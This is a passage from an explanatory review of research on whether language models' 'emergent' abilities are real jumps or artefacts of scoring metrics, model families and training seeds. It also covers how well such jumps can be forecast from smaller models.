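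Wei's other evidence is less convincing. He shows that scores on some written tasks also rise sharply under BIG-bench's partial-credit metrics, at the same model size as under exact match. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues had used BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, for this comparison. But BLEU behaves roughly like an exact match on two and a half tokens, and ROUGE-L-Sum is also sharp, so a jump that appears under these metrics too could still be partly a product of scoring.

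Schaeffer and colleagues made their claim about metrics more cautious between versions. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities may genuinely appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. However, some of that evidence comes from following a single model through training, and a sudden change during training need not produce a jump between finished models of different sizes.

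## Do the jumps disappear when the same tasks are scored another way?

On some tasks the jump disappears under a different score, while on others it remains or shrinks to a sharp bend. The experiments give good evidence that some measure of performance improves before the jump, mixed evidence that the jump disappears under a continuous score, and little evidence that researchers could have predicted where it would come. People debating the jumps often treat these three claims as one. A continuous score is one that can change by any small amount, such as cross-entropy loss or the Brier score.

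### What improves before the jump

Wei and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks that they consider emergent for LaMDA. Three of the tasks (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling) require written answers, and the other three are classification tasks with fixed options. On all six, models with up to about 27 billion parameters score close to random by the usual metrics. A loss that fell over this range would indicate some kind of progress that the usual metrics don't detect, while a flat loss would mean that the small models were getting no better at the tasks.

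The loss fell on all six tasks. On the three written ones, it fell even among models with error rates of nearly 100 percent. However, the loss curves for these three tasks have what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow", a point where the loss starts falling faster, at the same scale as the jump in the usual score.

The elbow matters because a steady fall in loss can by itself make a score rise late. The table shows five hypothetical models of increasing size. The loss is for a whole answer, so a model's probability of writing that answer is exp(−loss).

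| Model | Loss, steady fall | Probability | Loss, with elbow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.2% | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.75 | 0.9% | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3% | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 11% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 37% | 1.0 | 37% |

If the loss falls steadily, the probability grows about 3.5 times at every step. It looks flat at first on a percentage axis, but the later rise is predictable from the smaller models. If the loss has an elbow, the fifth model's performance can't be predicted from the first four. The scoring rule can explain the late rise in the steady case, but it can't explain an elbow, because the elbow is in the loss. Wei and colleagues don't measure how sharp the real elbows are, so the real ones may be much milder than this one.

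### Falling loss without better answers

On classification tasks, a falling loss is weaker evidence of progress, because the loss can fall for the correct and incorrect options at once. Wei and colleagues found this when they plotted the average log probabilities of both. They attribute it to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The probabilities of the options still add up to 1, but the logarithm makes the loss very large when a probability is near zero, so avoiding such values lowers the average loss on every option.

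In an invented example, each question has two options, and each model gives the correct option one probability on half the questions and a different probability on the rest. The Brier score here is averaged over the two options, so a model that always gives both options 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Accuracy | Average of those probabilities | Loss, correct option | Loss, incorrect option | Brier score |
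|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.99 or 0.01 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.80 or 0.20 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.60 or 0.40 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Largest | 0.90 or 0.60 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.61 | 0.09 |

The small, medium and large models can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They differ only in how evenly they spread probability across the options, yet both the loss and the Brier score improve with each increase in size. Spreading probability more evenly can by itself lower the loss to 0.69 and the Brier score to 0.25. It doesn't change the average probability of the correct option, which is also a continuous score but stays at 0.50 until a model has learned something about the answers.

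In Wei and colleagues' results, accuracy rises substantially at the scale where the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separate. A model needs that gap to choose correctly. The loss on these tasks improves before the jump, but this doesn't show that the small models were getting better at choosing. The curves for one of the three tasks, a very small one on logical arguments, may also be noisy.

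Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the OPT models. The perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) of the correct options fell smoothly on almost all the BIG-bench tasks they tested. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the perplexity of the incorrect options also fell, and that the two perplexities began to diverge only at the end of training.

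Both can also improve without hedging, because a model may learn what kind of answer a question calls for before it learns the answer. Asked which element has atomic number 26, it might raise the probabilities of "iron" and "copper" equally and lower the probabilities of words that aren't elements. The loss on "iron" would fall, but the model would be no better at choosing between the two.

### Partial credit for written answers

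The jump also remained when Wei and colleagues scored three emergent written tasks with BIG-bench's partial-credit metrics, but this test is less demanding than it sounds. A survey by Berti and colleagues lists modified arithmetic, periodic elements and phonetic transliteration among the tasks that jumped under partial credit. In the first two, the answer is a single number or word. BLEU and ROUGE compare whole words, so if the answer is 560, they give 559 no more credit than 12. On such tasks they hardly differ from exact match, and only BLEURT, the learned measure of similarity, could reward a near miss.

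Transliteration is a fairer test because its answers are whole sentences. But BLEU can jump even if the models improve gradually on individual words. The bend in the loss curve is better evidence that something about the models' transliteration changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 models' answers on their two arithmetic tasks by accuracy and by token edit distance, a finer measure that counts the tokens that need correcting. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped while edit distance improved smoothly. This supports the claims that small models improve before the jump and that the jump can vanish under another measure.

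The curves cover only four models, though, and none of them has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves that Schaeffer and colleagues call smooth. The tasks were plain arithmetic, so the result doesn't show how edit distance would behave on modified arithmetic, where a model also has to infer a rule.

### The Brier score on LaMDA

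The most direct way to test whether a jump disappears under another metric is to rescore the same models' outputs on the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they scored the tasks with the Brier score instead.

The test covers very few of the 67 tasks on the emergent list. Du and colleagues count four in the published figure. Berti and colleagues say that changing the metric removed the jump on three, and that the task pairing Swahili proverbs with English ones had no jump even under multiple-choice grade. Wei and colleagues list that task as emergent, so this is another disagreement about what counts as a jump.

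A more serious objection, from Du and colleagues, is that the smaller LaMDA models did no better than guessing on the Brier score either. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options. Because the published scores are so low, Du's team suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options. If so, giving every option equal probability would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these values. The smooth improvement among the smaller models could therefore be the kind of hedging shown in the table above, with real skill appearing only in the largest model.

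However, a model can score worse than this baseline and still answer more accurately than chance. Suppose a model assigns 99 percent probability to its chosen answer on every two-option question and is right 60 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving both options equal probability. Du and colleagues are right that a falling Brier score doesn't prove that the small models were learning the task, but the models could have been learning it even while their scores were worse than the baseline.

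The average probability of the correct option would be a better test, because hedging doesn't affect it. In the 60 percent example it would be about 0.60, clearly above the 0.50 expected from guessing. One of BIG-bench's preferred metrics, "correct_prob_mass", appears to measure something very similar, but Schaeffer and colleagues used only the Brier score to rescore the LaMDA tasks.

### Rescoring with more models

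A later study tested far more models and found that results varied by task. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option. The score for each question is −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to all the options. They averaged this score over questions, and higher is better.

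Accuracy jumped on MMLU and on BIG-bench's arithmetic and Persian question-answering tasks. Under the continuous score, performance improved smoothly on the Persian task but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. The models and the scoring rule were the same for all three tasks, so the metric can't fully explain every jump.

The new score removes one flaw of the ordinary Brier score, which depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. But a model can still score higher by hedging. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores −0.75 on average, while one that gives each option 0.25 scores −0.56. Some of the smooth improvement on the Persian task may therefore come from smaller models becoming less overconfident.

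Wu and Lo also found an almost linear relation between accuracy and their score on all three datasets. For arithmetic and MMLU, this means marking answers as right or wrong contributed little to the jump. It also suggests that the two Persian curves differ in degree more than in kind, because a nearly linear relation can't turn a perfectly even climb into a steep jump.

Their continuous score did reveal changes during the flat stretch, but easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions. One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOPs gave the correct option an average probability of only 18 percent, and gave 29 percent to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". If models learn to answer the simpler question first, their performance on the real one can worsen before it improves.

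Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how well models of different sizes learned the facts in them. Even validation loss, a continuous measure of prediction error on text kept out of training, showed a sharp transition with model size. This is good evidence that continuous scores can jump, though learning invented biographies isn't a BIG-bench task.

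Continuous scores can also jump within one training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked small models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved versions of a model. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and copying the later version's patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. The split that Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failed training runs also persists under a continuous score.

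### Plotting scores against loss instead of size

Du and colleagues changed the horizontal axis as well as the score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved versions of each during training. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss (the cross-entropy loss on the training text).

On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exams), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems). Three BIG-bench tasks also had a threshold, but they were apparently scored with their usual metrics, so these results don't show whether the threshold would disappear under a different one.

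For MMLU and C-Eval, Du's team also tried two continuous scores, the average probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The average probability stayed flat and then began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy, even though it has no cut-off between right and wrong. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but it was still no better than the baseline of 0.75. The average probability is stronger evidence, because hedging can't mask progress on it or create a false appearance of progress.

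Models of different sizes but with the same loss had nearly the same scores, which suggests that the threshold depends on loss rather than size. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore match a larger one trained on less. Du and colleagues tested this while keeping the tokeniser, training text and model design fixed. They also trained 28 smaller models on no more than 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to random on the four datasets with a threshold.

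Changing the axis can't show whether the rise is steep in terms of model size. Any axis that keeps the models in the same order leaves a flat stretch flat, but it can stretch or compress the climb that follows. Du and colleagues relate loss (L) to the number of parameters (N) by a standard formula:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.5 and the rest of the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 then takes about 1.7 times as many parameters, while reducing it from 1.7 to 1.6 takes ten times as many. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters, a score that rises linearly as the loss falls would rise steeply just past the threshold and level off later.

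The tipping point is therefore evidence of a threshold rather than a sudden jump. Du and colleagues describe the improvement on their four datasets as gradual. Their loss value of 2.2 can't be applied to LaMDA or PaLM, because loss depends on the training text and the tokeniser.

### Could anyone have predicted the jumps?

Most of these experiments involved no forecasting. Their curves already include the large models, and a curve that looks smooth in hindsight can still be hard to extrapolate. The table shows how each main experiment bears on the three claims.

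| Experiment | Did anything improve before the jump? | Did the jump vanish under a continuous score? | Was there a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: loss on six LaMDA tasks | Yes, but perhaps only through hedging on three | No clear answer; an elbow remained on three | No |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: GPT-3 arithmetic | Yes | Yes, by token edit distance | No |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: Brier score on LaMDA | Yes, but perhaps only through hedging | Yes, on three tasks | No |
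| Du and colleagues: MMLU and C-Eval | The Brier score did, but not beyond guessing | No | No |
| Wu and Lo: MMLU and BIG-bench tasks | Some questions improved while others got worse | On Persian questions, but not on arithmetic or MMLU | Yes |

Wei and colleagues say that their loss curves provide no straightforward way to predict emergence. The loss improves throughout, so it doesn't show when the usual score will start to rise. The elbow would be a clearer signal, but it comes at the same scale as the jump, so it gives no advance warning.

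*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why continuous scores help so little. The team, which included all three researchers who ran the LaMDA test, evaluated five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question tracked training compute.

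On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 percent of the questions. Considering only the probabilities of the listed options reduced that share to 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score made little or no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

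Much of the predictability is therefore lost when the correct option's probability is compared with those of a few specific wrong options, which also change with scale. This happens before any answer is marked right or wrong. The Brier score includes this comparison, so it can be continuous and still hard to predict. The 2024 team suggest that forecasters should model the wrong options as well. However, their correlations are for individual questions and don't directly test whether forecasters could locate a jump on a whole task.

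Wu and Lo attempted such a forecast. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian task, this matched the later rise better than a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. But they had located each threshold by eye on the full accuracy curve, and they chose the shapes of their fitted curves to match patterns they had already observed. The small models' results evidently contained some information about the rise, but a forecaster with only those results would have had to recognise it without knowing where the jump was.

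## Does a task's label hold for other models, and can its jump be forecast?

Tasks that improve steadily in one model family often do so in another, but the only available comparison suggests that tasks labeled abrupt in one family often don't improve abruptly in another. Researchers can accurately estimate a model's missing score, even on a task that jumps, when they have results from similar models. Their errors are much larger when they predict the score of a model bigger than any they have tested.

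### The same tasks on OPT

Xia and colleagues ran 74 multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks on the OPT models, then chose 12 that they labelled as linear and 6 that they labelled as breakthroughs. OPT makes a good comparison with GPT-3 because five of the six OPT sizes they tested, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, also exist in GPT-3. Every model in both families trained on 300 billion tokens, although about 120 billion of OPT's were repeats. They also put two solved examples in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did.

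Neither paper compares its labels with the other's, so the counts below come from matching the tasks by name. The last row covers all 74 tasks, including the 56 that Xia and colleagues did not label.

| Label on OPT | Smooth (Wei) | Emergent (Wei) | Flat (Wei) | Other (Wei) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All tasks tested | 20 | 30 | 11 | 13 | 74 |

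Seven of the 12 linear tasks (58 percent) are on Wei and colleagues' smooth list, compared with 27 percent of all 74 tasks. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, seven or more matches would occur about one time in 75. The breakthrough tasks match the emergent label hardly more often than chance would predict. Three of the six are emergent, compared with 41 percent of all 74, and six tasks picked at random would include at least three emergent ones nearly half the time. However, six tasks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

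Fifteen tasks have a clear verdict from both papers, either steady or abrupt. The verdicts agree on ten of them, when about eight would agree by chance. These are the five conflicts:

| Task | What it tests | Wei and colleagues | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-of-speech detection | Naming the device in a sentence | Emergent | Linear |
| Misconceptions | Telling true statements from popular errors | Emergent | Linear |
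| Strange stories | Understanding characters' motives | Emergent | Linear |
| Human organs senses | Facts about the body | Smooth | Breakthrough |
| Implicatures | Whether an indirect reply means yes or no | Smooth | Breakthrough |

Figure-of-speech detection is the most striking case because it also has high breakthroughness in the BIG-bench paper. Wei and colleagues list periodic elements, another of that paper's breakthrough tasks, as smooth. Xia and colleagues also tested periodic elements but put it in neither of their groups.

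Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Xia and colleagues describe one model family, OPT, while Wei and colleagues give each task a single label for three families. A task that jumps in LaMDA and climbs steadily in OPT could therefore be correctly labeled "emergent" in one paper and "linear" in the other. The papers also treat the random baseline differently. On a task about choosing helpful, honest and harmless replies, Wei and colleagues found no model better than chance, yet the task is linear on OPT. The linear label doesn't depend on the baseline, so OPT's scores may have risen evenly without ever getting clearly above chance.

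Small tests add noise as well, because Xia and colleagues saved computing power by using only tasks with fewer than 1,000 questions.

Some conflicts between labels probably reflect real differences between models. Matching lines of computer code to descriptions is a breakthrough task for OPT, but GPT-3 and LaMDA stayed near chance, while PaLM rose above it. The largest OPT and GPT-3 models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, so scale alone can't explain why OPT apparently jumped and GPT-3 did not.

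### Fourteen tasks and a smaller model

On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM 62B did better than chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. This is stronger evidence that the model size at which performance on a task jumps depends on the model family.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 12.6 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
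| LaMDA 137B | 137 billion | 674 billion | 4.9 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Four of the 14 tasks involve wordplay or figurative language. Two of these are on metaphors, one is on cryptic crossword clues and one is on guessing films from emojis. Six others ask a model to solve logic grids, solve linguistics puzzles, find the odd word out, spot anachronisms, work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, or interpret unusual combinations of concepts. The remaining four cover reading comprehension, the steps needed to reach a goal, words drawn with keyboard characters, and questions in Persian.

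Wei and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from PaLM's design or its training text, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Nobody has separated these causes, because that would mean training several very large models that differ in one respect at a time. The amount of training data per parameter may also matter. PaLM 62B was trained on over seven times as many tokens per parameter as GPT-3 (see table), and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that developers probably did not train the models of that period in the best way.

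But better text alone was not enough. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on the same 780 billion tokens but stayed near chance on all 14 tasks. For the Persian questions, Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters.

The model size at which a training technique starts to help has also shifted. In early experiments, fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions improved its performance on new tasks only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another team soon got the same effect at 11 billion with a different model design. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a threshold found in one model family will apply to another.

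### OPT partway through training

A model family has only a few sizes, but researchers can also test checkpoints, which are versions of each model saved during training. Xia and colleagues tested between 18 and 36 checkpoints for each OPT size. A large model partway through training may predict text about as well as a smaller finished one, so the checkpoints provide data points between the finished models.

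Xia and colleagues compared all the checkpoints by validation perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text kept out of its training. Averaged over the 74 tasks, checkpoints with the same perplexity had similar accuracy whatever their size. Size therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it helped models reach a lower perplexity. For a given amount of training compute, smaller models, apart from the smallest, were more accurate than larger ones because the larger ones were at an earlier stage of training.

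On the six breakthrough tasks, average accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. At about the same point, the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to favour the correct options. On the 12 linear tasks, accuracy rose gradually as perplexity fell.

The curves for single tasks fluctuate a good deal between checkpoints. Even so, Xia and colleagues found that accuracy on the breakthrough tasks grew gradually during training, although it jumps in a comparison of only the finished models. They take this as support for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a finer measurement makes jumps disappear.

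But Xia and colleagues kept the same accuracy measure throughout. The extra data points smoothed the curves, so the result is little evidence about the effect of metrics. It instead supports the explanation that some jumps are gradual rises that fall between two tested model sizes. Xia and colleagues tested no model size between 30 and 175 billion parameters, but 32 checkpoints of the largest model help fill that gap.

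Xia and colleagues judged the shapes by eye on only six tasks, and noise can make an abrupt rise look gradual, so their findings call for caution. A checkpoint is also an imperfect substitute for a finished model of intermediate size, even if the two have the same perplexity.

A gradual rise can still be hard to predict. Someone with only models that had a perplexity above 8 would have seen little of the later gain on the breakthrough tasks. Xia and colleagues say that predicting the curve of a specific task remains difficult.

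### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data in the same way, can end up with very different abilities. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and usually the order in which it sees the data. Scaling curves normally show one training run per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues measured this by training many models that differed only in their seeds.

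| Task | Models | Runs per setting | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Up to 8 layers | 250 | Counting through 60 numbers after training on at most 30 |
| Addition | Up to 12 layers | 200 | Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits |
| Forming questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | Using the correct rule of English grammar |
| MMLU exams | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | Giving valid, and if possible correct, answers |

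On the addition task, none of the smallest models could handle numbers longer than those in training. When the models reached three layers, or two attention heads (units that look up earlier tokens) in each layer, the runs suddenly split into a group that still failed and a group that did well. In still larger models, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, at a larger size than the one where successes first appeared.

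A gradual change in the odds of success can produce abrupt curves. Suppose a failed run scores 5 percent and a successful one scores 90, and the chance of success rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20 across six models of increasing size.

| | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| Average over many seeds | 5, 22, 39, 56, 73, 90 |
| One run per size | 5, 5, 5, 90, 90, 90 |
| Another run per size | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 90 |
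| A third run per size | 5, 90, 5, 5, 90, 90 |

The average rises by exactly 17 points at each step, but about 61 percent of the possible single-run curves contain one clean jump from 5 to 90, most often at the fourth model. The rest fall back at least once. Two laboratories could train the same six models, differing only in their seeds, and find that the task jumps at different points.

The same task can also produce a steady curve if successive models all fall in the same group, because the curve then follows that group's slowly changing average. This is why Zhao and colleagues found both steep and nearly linear curves on the same task. Using the same seed at every size doesn't prevent this variation, because a seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

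Luck can even make bigger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues made their models wider, average accuracy on the counting task first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept getting better, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

The third task concerns how English turns statements into questions. In "The child who can swim will win", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, giving "Will the child who can swim win?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Can the child who swim will win?" The question examples in training fit both rules, but other sentences in the training text pointed to one rule or the other. When 90 percent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, so the larger models were more consistent, whether right or wrong.

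### Do the two groups survive a continuous score?

Exact match could have created the split by turning small differences into success or failure. To check, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token over all answers, a score with no cut-off between right and wrong. The addition models still formed two groups. So did the counting models at some sizes, although the failed runs were more spread out.

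The MMLU experiment tests whether the same thing happens in a real language model. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished Qwen2.5 model, replaced part of its last layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher.

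The two groups at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). At 5 percent, groups appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The loss on the training text, however, varied smoothly across seeds, so ordinary training noise can't explain the split.

The larger Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored around or above the guessing level with 10 percent exam questions. This apparent consistency is harder to judge because the paper reports 80 runs for the model in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

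This experiment is only partly comparable to BIG-bench. The runs that scored near zero failed because they did not produce an answer in the required format, and many "successful" runs scored little better than guessing. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade compares the probabilities of the listed options, so a model always gives a valid answer. The jump in this experiment mostly reflects learning the answer format, a narrower skill than knowing the answers.

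If a BIG-bench task behaves like the addition task, its label could depend on which training runs the developers happened to get, which might explain some of the conflicts between OPT and the other families. Nobody knows how many tasks behave this way, because the addition and counting models are tiny and no one has trained a model the size of GPT-3 hundreds of times.

### Filling gaps in past results

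Forecasting is easier when the missing result lies among known ones. Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They hid some at random and trained a small neural network to predict them from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

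R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The network reached an R² of 0.95 on tasks that Wei and colleagues did not list as emergent and 0.94 on those they did. Modified arithmetic, a breakthrough task in the BIG-bench paper, was among the five most predictable tasks, along with qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings, which improve steadily.

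These figures don't mean that anyone could have predicted the jumps in advance, because in the main experiments every model family, model size and task in the hidden results also appears somewhere in the training records. Ye and colleagues call this interpolation. For example, when the network predicts a GPT-3 model's score on modified arithmetic with two solved examples, it may already have that model's scores with one and three examples, as well as results on closely related versions of the task. Ye and colleagues say the network probably succeeds because it can infer the jump for some records once it has seen it in others.

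R² also overstates how well the network predicts, because much of the variation in scores comes from some tasks being easier than others. A much simpler method, which adds one number for each model to one for each combination of task and prompt length, already reaches an R² of 0.71. Predicting how scores rise and fall within a task is a harder test, and on it the average correlation between the network's predictions and the real scores was 0.82.

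The second problem is that a jump makes a high R² easier to get. With a typical error of 5 points, R² would be 0.97 for a task whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points because they leap from near zero to a high level, but only 0.31 for a task whose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. Modified arithmetic may look so predictable partly because its scores vary so much.

### Predicting a larger model

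Ye and colleagues then made the problem harder by hiding whole groups of results. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Hidden results | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random results | 0.95 | 5 points |
| All results for a model on a task | 0.93 | 6 points |
| All results for a family on a task | 0.89 | 7 points |
| A set of families on a set of tasks | 0.86 | 8 points |
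| All results for the largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 points |
| All results for the largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 points |

The network predicted a model family's scores on a task fairly well when its training data included other families' scores on that task but not that family's. Its predictions were much worse for the largest models. For the largest PaLM, they were only slightly better than a forecast that gives every task the same average score.

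PaLM is especially hard to forecast because the family has only two smaller models, and 25 BIG-bench tasks first rose above chance with the largest model. But a developer would want a forecast in exactly this situation. The network also tended to overestimate performance, and in several of its worst forecasts it predicted jumps that did not happen.

A few results from a new model make predictions of its other results much more accurate. When Ye and colleagues used 10 percent of the hidden results to choose between versions of the network, R² rose to 0.82 for GPT-3 and 0.57 for PaLM. Adding those results to the training data instead raised it to 0.88 and 0.68. This could save a developer much of the cost of testing a finished model, but it can't be used to predict what a model will do before it is trained.

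Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested forecasts more directly, using data from 36 model sizes across 11 designs and five orders of magnitude in training compute. The research group estimated each model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. To check the method, it fitted the curve to the weaker models only and compared the forecast with the stronger models' results.

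Forecasts of overall scores on BIG-bench Hard and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Single BIG-bench tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but some had much larger ones, particularly tasks with multiple-choice scoring. The forecasts were still better than chance or using each task's average.

Overall scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks, partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If forecasts for 23 tasks are each off by about 15 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for their average is off by only about 3. An overall forecast can therefore be accurate even when the forecasts for individual tasks are far off.

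Epoch AI also found that the method needs models to have already made some progress on the task. When scores are close to chance, small errors in them can change the prediction a lot. For a task with four options, the S-curve runs from 25 to 100 percent. If two models of increasing size score 26 and 28 percent, a curve through those points predicts 46 percent after two more steps of the same size. If the first score is 27 instead of 26, the prediction falls to 32 percent. On a test with a few hundred questions, a one-point difference could easily be due to luck.

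Fine-tuning may give earlier warning of a jump. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on an emergent task improved on it at smaller scales than usual. Small models may therefore have enough capacity for some tasks they fail, but see too few relevant examples in ordinary training text.

### What size explains in newer models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2025 Oxford master's thesis, analyses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each task, the thesis fits an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

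Model size explained between 12 percent of the variation in scores on "web of lies", a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, and 52 percent on "ruin names", which asks for the funniest small change to a name. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had listed "ruin names" among the tasks on which models did better than chance but did not improve with scale, so even a label of that kind can change with newer models.

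The collection mixes many families, training methods and fine-tuned versions, so two models of the same size can have very different scores. A single family could still improve smoothly on each task, so the modest percentages don't mean that the tasks improve abruptly. The result does show that parameter count is a weak basis for predicting how a model from an arbitrary family will do.

A model that does unusually well for its size on one task tends to do unusually well on others, so its scores on other tasks add information beyond its size. In the thesis, the average correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.64 across the 4,395 models, and 0.48 after removing the estimated effect of size.

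The thesis used this in a forecasting test, fitting each method to the lowest 80 percent of scores on a task and then predicting the top 20 percent. The errors are on a stretched scale and can't be converted directly into percentage points, but they can be compared across methods.

| Basis for the forecast | Squared error, lowest 80 percent | Squared error, top 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
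| Main patterns in the scores on the other 18 tasks | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Abilities estimated from size and the other 18 tasks | 0.86 | 1.16 |

All three methods predicted the top scores less accurately than the scores they had been fitted to. Using results from other tasks cut the error by more than half compared with using model size alone. The difference between the last two methods was small and could be due to chance.

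The errors vary widely between tasks. On "temporal sequences", which asks when a person could have gone somewhere and which Wei and colleagues list as emergent with PaLM, forecasting from model size alone gave an error of 25.3. Using estimated abilities reduced the error to 5.9, still that method's largest on any task. On "penguins in a table", which is on the smooth list, the error was 1.1 with size alone and 0.08 with estimated abilities. But "navigate", which was labeled flat in 2022, had an error of only 0.5 with estimated abilities, so the old labels are at best a rough guide to which tasks are hard to forecast now.
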